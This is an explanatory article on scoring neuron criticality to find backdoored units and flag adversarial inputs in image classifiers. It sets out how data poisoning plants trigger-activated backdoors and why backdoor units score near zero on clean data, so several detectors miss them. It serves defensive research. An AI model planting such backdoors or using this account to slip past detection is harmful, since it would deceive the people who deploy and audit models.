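# Detecting poisoned and anomalous units in neural networks by measuring how critical each unit is

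## What is a critical unit, and what is a poisoned one?

A neural network computes in layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron's criticality is how much the network's output changes when someone removes, scales or perturbs that neuron. Engineers use such measures to shrink networks and explain their predictions. Security researchers use them to search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and that appear only when the input contains a certain pattern. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal a backdoor, which is a risk for the many organisations that download their models or pay another company to train them.

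### Units and ablation

A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a non-linear function. For a whole layer, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a_i holds the outputs, or activations, of layer i. A common choice for φ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

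A "unit" here is either a single neuron or, in a convolutional network (the usual design for images), a channel. Each neuron in a channel covers one patch of the picture, and all of them share the same weights, known as a filter, so researchers score and remove the channel as a whole. A network has far fewer units than weights. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, count 4,810 units in ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights.

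The plainest way to measure criticality is ablation, which means forcing a unit to zero and observing what changes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, set a unit's weights and bias to zero, run held-out images through the damaged network and record the fall in accuracy. Wu and Wang zero the weights but keep the bias, so that a removed unit may still pass on a constant. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, give a finer score that needs no change in the predicted class. For unit i with activation a_i, on input x, it is

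c_i = |F(x) − F(x, with a_i set to 0)| ≈ |a_i · ∂F/∂a_i|

where F(x) is the network's output. The right-hand side approximates the effect from the gradient, which is much faster than rerunning the network once for every unit. Both expressions contain x, so the score describes a unit on a given input, or on average over a given set of inputs.

Scoring units one at a time is a compromise, because there are too many possible groups of units to ablate them all. Xiao and colleagues count 4,224 filters in a ten-class VGG-16, another standard image classifier, which gives roughly 2^4224 groups.

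### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoored classifier outputs a label chosen by the attacker, called the target label, whenever the input contains a pattern called the trigger. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that identified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than one per cent. Attackers usually create a backdoor by data poisoning. They add the trigger to a small share of the training images and change those images' labels to the target label, and training then runs as normal. An attacker who controls the training can also edit the weights directly. Both methods produce a poisoned model, which is a model whose weights contain the backdoor.

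Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that a backdoored model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target label. An attacker wants both to be high. One of Wu and Wang's ResNet-18 models, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), had a clean accuracy of 93.73% and an attack success rate of 99.97%. A backdoor unit is one whose removal sharply lowers the attack success rate but barely changes clean accuracy.

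*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes images that already belong to the target class when calculating the attack success rate, while some other researchers leave them out. When these images are counted, a healthy classifier with ten equally common classes scores about 10%, because it labels the target class correctly. A rate of about 10% after a repair may therefore not be a sign that any of the backdoor remains.

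Adversarial examples cause similar mistakes in models that nobody has poisoned, and Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker changes only the input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies it. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), places adversarial examples at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. A backdoor attack involves both stages, since someone must plant the behaviour during training and present the trigger after deployment.

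The two are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone. TrojAI, a US government research programme, produced 19,264 trained models for testing detectors, about half of them with backdoors. Its organisers write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that when a patch on an image causes a strong misclassification, the cause could be a backdoor or an adversarial example. Bad training also caused confusion, because a network that keeps mistaking one class for another can resemble a poisoned one. The organisers tried to build models that were accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major problem. So an input that fools a model is weak evidence that anyone has tampered with the weights.

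### Suspect inputs, suspect units, suspect models

Once a system is in use, a detector can check each input as it arrives and hold back those that seem to contain a trigger or to be adversarial. A correct alarm does not prove that the network is poisoned, because adversarial examples can also fool a clean network.

Deciding whether a model is suspect requires a single verdict on its weights, normally before deployment. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) divides this task into determining whether the model is benign or backdoored and, if it is backdoored, which class is poisoned. A detector can do both correctly without identifying any individual unit.

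"Is this unit suspect?" is a question of localisation, which means identifying the units that carry the backdoor. Ranking the units does not by itself show whether the model is poisoned, because every ranking has a top, even in a healthy network. A method that always removes the highest-scoring one per cent of units will remove some from any network. To support a verdict on the model, the scores must also differ between poisoned and healthy networks.

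The literature does not always separate these matters. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defence, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) sort the tasks into finding malicious samples, detecting backdoors and removing them. They have no separate heading for localisation, although a removal method that prunes units has to choose which ones. They also found that most papers do not discuss what a defence does to a model with no backdoor. This omission matters to a buyer who does not know whether their model has one because, according to the TrojAI report, repairing a clean model lowers its accuracy with no benefit.

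### What the defender has

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed operate after training, when any poisoning has already happened. In the setting that Wu and Wang call typical, the defender has downloaded the model from an untrusted party and has its weights and a small number of clean examples. Their main experiments used 500 clean images, one per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) likewise describes a class of defences that need only the model and a few correctly labelled samples.

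Many methods take their clean examples from the model's own training data, which Abad and colleagues consider unrealistic for models that circulate through public repositories. They suggest it would be fairer to assume that the defender has similar data from outside the training set. Popovic and colleagues assume still less access, letting the defender run the model on a few clean samples but not inspect its internals. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* allows no samples, only queries to the last part of the network. Ablation is impossible under either restriction because it requires direct control of the internal units.

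The defender almost never has the trigger. The supplier keeps the training data, so the defender has no poisoned images to study, and a check before deployment happens too early to observe a real attack. Popovic and colleagues add that the developer of a safety-critical system cannot wait until a user is harmed to get an example.

### A toy classifier

A classifier with three units shows what the missing trigger costs. It chooses between the attacker's target class and one other class, and computes two logits:

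- target logit = 2·h1 + 8·h2
- other logit = 3·h3

On a clean image of the other class, h1 = 0.5 and h3 = 1. The remaining unit is h2 = ReLU(u − 1), where u is a signal from earlier in the network. This signal is 0.8 on clean images and 2 when the trigger is present. Suppose the trigger does not change h1 or h3.

On the clean image, u − 1 is −0.2, so h2 is 0. The target logit is 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0 = 1 and the other logit is 3, so the classifier is correct. With the trigger, h2 becomes 1, the target logit rises to 1 + 8 = 9 and the other logit stays at 3, so the classifier predicts the target class. Ablating each unit in turn gives the following logits, with the target first.

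| Unit removed | Clean image | Same image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 against 3, correct | 9 against 3, hijacked |
| h1 | 0 against 3, correct | 8 against 3, hijacked |
| h2 | 1 against 3, correct | 1 against 3, correct |
| h3 | 1 against 0, wrong | 9 against 0, hijacked |

On the clean image, h3 is the most critical unit, because removing it lowers a logit by 3 and flips the answer. Removing h1 takes off 1, and removing h2 takes off nothing. On the triggered image, h2 goes from least to most critical, because removing it lowers the target logit by 8 and restores the right answer. The two columns use the same weights and differ only in the input.

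A defender with only clean images sees only the clean column, where h2 looks the same as a unit that contributes nothing. The gradient shortcut also misses h2, because it multiplies the derivative, 8, by an activation of 0. More clean images would not help as long as u stays below 1 on all of them. The fact that h2 is inactive on clean inputs might itself be a clue, which is a topic for the section "Do a backdoor unit's activations give it away?".

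An adversarial example differs from poisoning in that it doesn't require a poisoned unit. Suppose the toy network is built without h2, which leaves a healthy classifier, and an attacker alters an image until h1 = 1.2 and h3 = 0.7. The logits are now 2.4 for the target class and 2.1 for the correct class, so the answer is wrong even though both units are working as trained. Pruning h1 would correct this one image, but it would also remove the evidence the classifier uses to recognise genuine members of the target class.

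In trained networks, too, how important a unit appears depends on the choice of inputs. Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNet, an early image network, after training it to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. The overall drop was small because accuracy was averaged over all the classes. With equal numbers of test images per class, a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by about 0.06 points. In the last convolutional layer, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

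Removing a unit can even improve accuracy on some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small digit classifier in which removing one unit cut overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%. How critical a unit appears depends on the inputs used to test it, and a backdoor unit is an extreme case. An analyst can find the bed unit by breaking the results down by class, because the test set includes bedrooms. But the test set contains no triggered images, so no breakdown of its results can show how a backdoor unit affects them.

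Researchers who plant their own backdoors do not face this obstacle. *UNIT* (2024), for example, defines backdoor neurons as the 1% of neurons in one layer that matter most when the model processes poisoned samples. This method is sensible for studying a backdoor whose trigger is known, but the buyer of a suspect model cannot use it.

### The concentration assumption

Unit-level defences assume that specific neurons, or small sub-networks, are predominantly responsible for the backdoor, as Xiao and colleagues state explicitly. They argue that the attacker's need to preserve clean accuracy encourages the network to learn the ordinary task and the hidden one largely independently. Some attacks concentrate the backdoor on purpose, by designing a trigger that strongly excites a few chosen neurons or by inserting a ready-made sub-network. Artificial Brain Stimulation is a detector that forces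 neurons to different activation levels and observes the outputs. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), it also assumes that one neuron or one group of neurons dominates the backdoor's effect.

The premise is that the backdoor sits in few units and that those units do little else, so a defender can remove them with little harm to the network's other behavior. The toy classifier meets both conditions by construction, since h2 carries the whole backdoor and does nothing else. If eight units shared the backdoor, each adding 1 to the target logit, removing any one of them would leave the logits at 8 against 3, and the attack would still succeed. The second condition is also open to dispute. *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defens* (2024) observes that most recent work assumes hardly any overlap between backdoor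 and clean filters, and reports filters that serve both tasks. Tests of the whole premise appear later, under "When is there no distinct unit to find?".

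## Does switching units off one at a time expose anomalous ones?

A simple way to look for suspicious units is to ablate each one in turn and inspect those with extreme criticality scores. In *Neural Criticality*, Diviš and Hrúz (2021) developed such a procedure for image classifiers and called it Neurons' Criticality Analysis. They adapted it from a check on car software that identifies the modules whose failure alone could be fatal. They mainly wanted to find the units that a self-driving car could not do without.

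### Scoring a unit by removing it

The score compares a network's answer on one image before and after the analyst sets a single filter's weights to zero. Let y be the intact network's confidence in the correct class, meaning the probability it assigns to that class. Let y′ be its confidence in the same class after the removal, and r its confidence in the strongest rival class after the removal. The score is

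- y − y′, if the correct class still wins and the drop is at least τ
- 1 / (1 − r), if the rival wins and r is below 0.5
- 2, if the rival wins and r is 0.5 or more
- 0 otherwise

where τ is a threshold that the analyst chooses in order to ignore small drops. Take an image that the intact network classifies correctly with a confidence of 0.90, and set τ to 0.

| Result of removing one filter | Calculation | Score |
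|---|---|---|
| Correct class still wins, at 0.65 | 0.90 − 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Rival class wins, at 0.40 | 1 / (1 − 0.40) | 1.67 |
| Rival class wins, at 0.70 | fixed value | 2 |

A drop in confidence scores at most 1 and a changed answer scores more than 1, so a score above 1 means that removing the unit made the network wrong. Diviš and Hrúz capped the score at 2 because early experiments produced values with several digits.

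The score jumps sharply when the rival class overtakes the correct one. If the correct class falls to 0.41 and the rival reaches 0.40, the score is 0.49. If the two values are swapped, the score is 1.69. Two units with almost the same effect can therefore end up far apart in the ranking.

To score a whole network, a program runs an image through the intact network and records the answer. Then, layer by layer, it masks one filter at a time, runs the image again and stores the score. It repeats this for each image, so scoring the 4,224 filters of VGG-16 on 150 images takes 633,600 masked runs.

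Diviš and Hrúz analysed four networks (VGG16, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0) that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested two classes, street signs and mountain bikes, with 150 images of each. They used only images for which the network's confidence in the correct class was above 0.8, and they set τ to 0 so that every change counted.

For mountain bikes, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 each had several units with scores above 1. The highest scores were mostly in the early projection layers, which compress many channels into a few. VGG16 has no projection layers and had the lowest scores.

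To check the ranking, they masked MobileNetV2's most critical units, apparently one at a time, and measured accuracy on images from the class that produced the ranking. Accuracy rose as the masked unit became less critical, reaching about 0.8 at around the fiftieth unit. The ranking therefore reflects how much the network depends on these units, at least for that class. Two classes are a narrow sample, however, because a unit like the bed detector that Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet could be vital for bedrooms and still score close to zero on mountain bikes.

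### Units whose removal helps

Removing a unit sometimes raises the network's confidence in the correct class, which makes the score negative. Diviš and Hrúz call such a unit anti-critical for that class. For example, if confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.91, the score is −0.06. They chose images with a starting confidence above 0.8, so confidence could not rise by more than 0.2 and the negative scores stayed small.

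A network does better without an anti-critical unit, but that is not a good reason to suspect the unit of doing something harmful, as the toy classifier from the previous section shows. The softmax function turns the classifier's logits into confidences by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total, which gives the correct class a confidence of 0.88 on the clean image. The scores of the three units are as follows.

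| Unit removed | Target logit | Correct logit | Confidence in the correct class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1, healthy | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| h2, backdoor | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0 |
| h3, healthy | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 2 |

The healthy units have both the highest and lowest scores, and the backdoor unit scores exactly zero. Unit h1 is anti-critical here only because it supplies the evidence for genuine members of another class. A backdoor unit that was slightly active on clean images would also score below zero, because it would add to the wrong logit. Its score alone would not distinguish it from h1.

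Diviš and Hrúz suggest that some anti-critical units could hypothetically be removed, but an earlier pruning experiment gives reason for caution. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) ablated each filter in turn in a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, and recorded the change in the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Removing some filters lowered the loss. They then pruned many filters in sequence without retraining. Accuracy was worse when they started with the filters whose removal had lowered the loss most than when they started with those whose removal had changed it least in either direction. They explain that the large individual changes add up and make the network unstable. Removing a unit may therefore help on its own but do harm when other units are removed too.

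Removing a neuron can also improve object detection networks, which both locate and name the objects in a picture. Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2022) extended the criticality score to these networks in *Neural Criticality Metric for Object Detection Deep Neural Networks*. They calculated statistics for each neuron on the validation images of COCO, a standard dataset for this task. Removing one neuron could significantly improve or worsen a network's precision in both naming and locating objects.

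### A test on adversarial images

Diviš and Hrúz also tested whether critical units make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. They altered images step by step, following the gradient of the network's error, until the attack reached a confidence above 0.5 or 20 steps had passed. They then masked the 100 units of MobileNetV2 that were most critical on ordinary images while the network classified the altered images.

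Masking the critical units did not restore the right answers in most cases, which it should have done if the attack worked only through those units. But masking several of them did raise accuracy, and Diviš and Hrúz write that knowing such units "could lead to on-the-fly diagnoses". They suggest that a car could occasionally set aside a video frame, mask a chosen combination of units and look for irregularities in the result.

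This is a possible use but not yet a detector, because the experiment provides neither a rule for raising the alarm nor a measured rate of false alarms. The researchers could also see the rise in accuracy only because they knew the true labels, which a car on the road does not have. Without labels, the only sign of an attack would be that the network's answer changes when a unit is masked. But these 100 units ranked highest because masking them disrupts answers on ordinary images, so a changed answer could come from an attack or from an ordinary picture of a mountain bike. A working detector would need units whose masking changes the answer much more often on adversarial images than on clean ones.

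The effect also depends on the network. Diviš and Hrúz found useful units only in the projection layers of MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, while masking hardly changed VGG16's accuracy on adversarial images. The section "Can learned gates and critical paths flag adversarial inputs?" covers another approach to the same problem, learning a gate for every unit.

### Cheaper scores

Because full ablation is slow, researchers often use quicker substitutes. The simplest is to treat the most active units as the most critical. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which this fails. For a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active unit in the image classifier ResNet-101 detects a ball, which is poor evidence for a breed of dog, and the second most active detects a dog's head. A unit influences the answer only through the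 later layers, so a strong activation makes no difference if those layers don't use it or if they cancel it out.

Multiplying the activation by the gradient accounts for the later layers. Liu and colleagues used this product to estimate the smallest set of units that would preserve the prediction. The ball detector dropped out of the top five, which now included detectors for a dog's ears and head. Another of the five responds to white stripes with dark edges. This puzzled the researchers until they looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white stripe between the dogs' eyes.

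Molchanov and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale than the single sheepdog picture. They compared several quick scores with full ablation using rank correlation, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. For AlexNet on ImageNet, average activation had a correlation of only 0.09 within layers, while activation times gradient reached 0.58.

They derive the gradient score from a Taylor expansion, which estimates the value of a function at one point from its value and slope at another. If C is the loss and h is the unit's activation, then

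C(h = 0) = C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h + R

where R is a remainder. Leaving out R gives the gradient shortcut from the previous section, |h · ∂C/∂h|, applied here to the loss.

One forward and one backward pass through the network give both factors for every unit at once. The approximation omits a remainder equal to half of h² times the second derivative of C at some point between 0 and h. The error is therefore large when the unit is strongly active and the slope of C changes a lot between h and 0.

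The gradient score can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a unit when the network is confident. Suppose one unit with activation h = 6 supplies all the evidence for the correct answer, and the network's confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−h)). The confidence is then 0.998, where the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. The gradient score predicts that removing the unit would lower the confidence by 6 × 0.0025, or about 0.015. Removing it actually lowers the confidence to 0.5, a drop more than 30 times as large.

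Molchanov and colleagues tested five combinations of network and dataset, and the gradient score's correlation with full ablation within layers ranged from 0.58 to 0.81. In the bird classifier, it was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth. When they ranked all the layers of that network together, the correlation was only 0.14, because the typical size of the score varies with depth. Rescaling the scores layer by layer raised it to 0.73. Without this step, a search for the most extreme units would mainly find units in layers where scores tend to be large.

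### Units that back each other up

Even exact ablation gives misleading scores when two units do the same job. If a network answers correctly as long as unit A or unit B is working, removing either one alone changes nothing. Both units score zero, although the network fails when both are removed.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, address this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. They imagine building the network by adding its units one at a time. A unit's score is the improvement in performance when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, adding A improves performance by 1 if it comes before B and by 0 if it comes after, so each unit scores 0.5.

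For a network with a set N of n units and a measure of performance V, such as accuracy, the score of unit i is

φ_i = (1/n) · Σ [V(S with i) − V(S)] / (n − 1 choose |S|)

where the sum runs over every group S of units that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in the group. The term "n − 1 choose |S|" counts the groups of that size, so that each size carries equal weight. The scores of all units add up to the performance of the whole network. Single ablation uses only one term of this sum, the one in which every other unit is present.

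Calculating the exact value is impossible for a large network, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders. They skip the part of each order where so few units are present that the network no longer works, and they stop sampling a unit once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. They also replace a removed filter's output with its average over a set of images, not with zero, so that the following layers receive a signal of normal size.

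One study computed Shapley scores for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters lowered the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random had no effect. The scores were also better than single ablation at identifying the filters that matter for particular classes, such as zebras and police vans.

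Ghorbani and Zou then looked for the filters that adversarial attacks exploit by redefining the performance measure V as the attacker's success rate minus the accuracy on clean images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the removal could still fool the repaired network with new images, so removing the filters that one particular attack relied on did not fix the underlying weakness.

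The rank correlation between these adversarial scores and the scores for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3, so a list of units that are critical on clean images is a poor guide to the units that an attack uses. Ghorbani and Zou got a more useful list by including attacked images, which they could generate from the network's gradients. To do the same for a backdoor, a defender would need images containing the trigger, and usually has none. Averaging over combinations of units does not solve this problem. If a unit's output is the same on every clean image, replacing it with its average changes nothing, whatever other units are present, so its Shapley value on those images is zero.

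### Extreme units in healthy networks

Healthy networks can have extremely critical units, so finding one is not alone a reason for suspicion. MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3 both have them, though nobody had planted anything in either network. Large language models provide more dramatic examples.

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal destroys a model's abilities. They first added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. They then switched off the top neuron, the top two, and so on, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

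Switching off just three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters and, by the paper's count, more than 1.1 billion neurons, raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. Its score fell to zero on all seven benchmarks tested, including mathematics and programming. The abstract mentions a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude alongside this model, but that figure comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B, whose perplexity went from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10^21. Perplexity in the larger model rose by a little over three orders of magnitude. In the other models, it took between 3 and 45 neurons to cause a collapse.

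Most of these neurons were in the outer layers, near the model's input and output. Within a layer, they were mainly in the down-projection, the step that compresses an enlarged internal representation back to its usual size. Qin and colleagues attribute this concentration to the compression, which creates an information bottleneck. The most critical units in MobileNetV2 were also in layers that compress. In both kinds of network, the design can explain the position of the extreme units without an attacker. Further training does not move them. When Qin and colleagues switched off the same three neurons in the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, from which the instruction-following version derives, its perplexity rose from 5.50 to 51,351.

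Testing one neuron at a time would probably have missed the critical neurons, because switching off a single one usually had little effect. The model's performance collapsed suddenly once enough of them were off together. Ranking neurons by activation or by gradient also worked poorly, since switching off up to 1,000 neurons chosen in these ways raised perplexity only modestly.

A further experiment suggests why the gradient is so uninformative here. Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by various factors instead of switching the neurons off.

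| Activation of the seven neurons | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.54 |
| 80% | 5.52 |
| 50% | 6.09 |
| 30% | 2,194 |
| 0% | 3,850,230 |

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and small changes to these neurons have almost no effect. The steep rise begins only below half strength, so the slope at the normal level doesn't reveal it. This is the same error as in the confident prediction above, on a much larger scale.

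These neurons are statistical outliers, because very few others in the same model matter as much, but that does not make them signs of tampering. None of these experiments compared poisoned networks with healthy ones. All 21 language models had extreme units, so a buyer who finds one in another model learns very little about whether someone has interfered with it.

An extreme score on clean data shows that the network depends heavily on that unit for its ordinary task. Safety engineers can use this information to protect the network against faults. Diviš and Hrúz recommend storing the weights of critical neurons in two places in memory and comparing the copies to detect errors. The score is also a reason not to prune the unit, since clean accuracy would suffer. But it does not rule out that the unit is poisoned, because the same filter can serve both the ordinary task and a backdoor.

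The backdoor unit that most defences look for scores near zero, at the other end of the scale, like h2 in the toy classifier. Many healthy units also score near zero, which is why Ghorbani and Zou could remove 20 random filters without changing Inception-v3's accuracy. Some methods search among these low-scoring units, and the section "How often do these measures name the right units?" covers their accuracy.

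## Can learned gates and critical paths flag adversarial inputs?

Ablation scores units one by one. Another approach is to find a critical path, which is a set of units that is enough by itself to produce the network's answer to a particular image. If adversarial images have unusual critical paths, a program could flag them by comparing each new image's path with those of ordinary images.

### Learning a gate for every unit

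Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, find these paths with a method they call Distillation Guided Routing. It gives each channel a control gate, which is a number that multiplies the channel's output. A gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged and a gate of 0 switches it off. For each image, an optimiser closes as many gates as it can while keeping the network's prediction nearly the same. The network's own weights stay fixed. The optimiser minimises

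−Σ p_i · log q_i + γ · Σ λ_k, with every λ_k ≥ 0

where p_i is the probability that the intact network assigns to class i, q_i is the probability that the gated network assigns to it, and λ_k is the gate of channel k. The sum −Σ p_i · log q_i, known as the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two networks agree. The term γ · Σ λ_k adds a cost for every open gate, and Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05. The true label does not appear in the formula, so the method works on an image whose correct class the defender doesn't know, and it finds a path for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one.

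Gates cannot be negative because a negative gate would reverse the sign of a channel's output and send later layers signals unlike any they normally receive. They can exceed 1, up to 10, so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones.

For each image, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It sets every gate to 1 and records the class that the intact network predicts.
2. It takes 30 gradient steps on the gates and resets any gate that has become negative to 0.
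3. After each step, it checks whether the gated network still predicts the same class.
4. From the steps that passed this check, it keeps the gates with the lowest value of the objective. If no step passed, it sets all the gates back to 1.
5. It joins the gates of all layers into one long list, which serves as a signature of the image.

Learning the gates for VGG-16 takes 30 forward and backward passes, while ablating every filter takes 4,224 forward passes. The gates also account for two units that can substitute for each other, which ablating one unit at a time misses. Closing both units' gates would change the prediction, so the optimiser has to leave at least one partly open.

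A unit that is inactive on the image does not affect the cross-entropy, so only the cost term pushes its gate down. Wang and colleagues use a step size of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, so each step also carries over nine-tenths of the previous one. With these settings, the gate of an inactive unit takes 29 steps to fall from 1 to 0, just within the limit of 30.

The toy classifier from the first section has signatures of only three numbers. Minimising the objective exactly, with γ at 0.05, gives these gates:

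| Input | Gate of h1 | Gate of h2 | Gate of h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Same image with the trigger | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Adversarial image, in the healthy version without h2 | 0.09 | no such unit | 0 |

On the clean image, the intact network puts the correct class ahead by 3 − 1 = 2. The gated network reaches nearly the same lead with h3 alone, since 0.62 × 3 is about 1.9. The critical path runs through h2 when the trigger is present and through h1 when an adversarial image fools the healthy version of the network.

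### Checks on VGG-16

Wang and colleagues extracted paths for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The average path contained 13.51% of VGG-16's channels, or about 570 of 4,224. Top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-ranked class is correct, stayed at 70.79%, but this was guaranteed because the method accepts only gates that preserve the highest-ranked class. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the five highest-ranked, is a better test, and it fell only slightly, from 89.99% to 88.54%. For comparison, they also tried simpler methods that repeatedly removed the 2% of weights or channels with the smallest values until the prediction changed. These stopped with about 89% of the network left.

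They then tested whether the units with the largest gates were the most critical. For each image, they took the intact network and switched off the 1% of path units with the largest gates, which is five or six channels, or 0.13% of the network. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points. Switching off the entire path reduced accuracy almost to zero.

The gates also reflect the image's content. In the later layers, images of the same class had similar gates, so clustering the gates roughly recovered the classes. Within one class, the paths varied with the picture's layout. Photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, fell into three groups: fish seen from the side, anglers holding a fish, and pictures that were hard to classify. The last group included a rotated photograph that nobody had attacked. Its path was drastically different from the others, so an unusual photograph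 can also produce an unusual path.

### From signatures to a detector

An adversarial image differs very little from the original, so Wang and colleagues expected the two images' paths to be similar in the early layers and separate later, and they found this pattern. When they altered a picture of a tabby cat so that the network identified it as a car wheel, the picture's gates in the later layers resembled those of real car wheels.

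To build detectors, they took 1, 5 or 10 training images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made an adversarial version of each image. They then trained three standard classifiers to distinguish the signatures of the ordinary images from those of the adversarial ones. The test set contained one new image per class and its adversarial version. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

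| Classifier | 1 image per class | 5 images per class | 10 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.879 | 0.894 | 0.904 |
| AdaBoost | 0.887 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.905 | 0.919 | 0.915 |

One image per class was almost enough. An earlier detector that Wang and colleagues cite reached 0.847. These results cover only targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the false class in advance. Wang and colleagues assigned the false classes at random, and a random choice among 1,000 classes is seldom similar to the true class.

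The method has trouble detecting attacks when the original and adversarial classes are similar. After an attack made the network classify the tabby cat as a "tiger cat", the path was hard to distinguish from the original, because the network uses largely the same units to recognise both kinds of cat. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, usually ends in a similar class. Wang and colleagues therefore left untargeted attacks out of the detection test, so the reported AUC describes only the easier case.

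### Paths without training

Learning the gates is also slow. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, timed it at 106 seconds per image for AlexNet and 406 seconds for ResNet-50. Instead of learning gates, they calculate an "effective path" directly from the activations and weights.

The calculation starts from the predicted class in the last layer. This output is a sum of contributions, each an activation multiplied by a weight. The program ranks the contributions and keeps the fewest that add up to at least half of the total. It then does the same for each neuron it has kept, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In the toy classifier, the target logit on the triggered image is 9, of which h1 contributes 1 and h2 contributes 8. Since 8 is more than half of 9, the path contains only h2.

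An effective path is a set of neurons and connections, so the paths of many images are easy to combine. Qiu and colleagues define the path of a class as the union of the paths of its correctly classified training images. They score a new image by the share of the connections in its path that also belong to the path of its predicted class. In LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, nearly all ordinary images scored 1, while most adversarial images scored less.

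In larger networks, the detector calculates this similarity separately for each layer and repeats the calculation for the class that the network ranks second. An adversarial image tends to match its second-ranked class unusually well, because that is often its true class. The detector adds up the similarities with learned weights and flags the image if the result is below a threshold.

On untargeted attacks, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 for LeNet, 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet and 0.88 to 0.89 for ResNet-50, with a low of 0.82 for one attack on ImageNet images. A targeted attack on AlexNet was easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.94. Qiu and colleagues also tested the gate signatures on the same attacks. Their own simplest detector beat the best gate-based one on all inputs except adversarial patches and random images. Its advantage was largest on untargeted attacks, which fits the weakness that Wang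 and colleagues had described.

A deployed detector will face attacks that were not in its training data. Qiu and colleagues added one type of attack at a time to the training data and measured the AUC on all types. The effective-path detector worked well on attacks not yet in its training data. The simplest gate-based detector improved abruptly on targeted attacks once the training data included them, which suggests that it had learned features of particular attacks. It had far more values to learn such features from, since a signature has 1,152 gates for AlexNet and 15,104 for ResNet-50, while the effective-path detector uses two similarities per layer.

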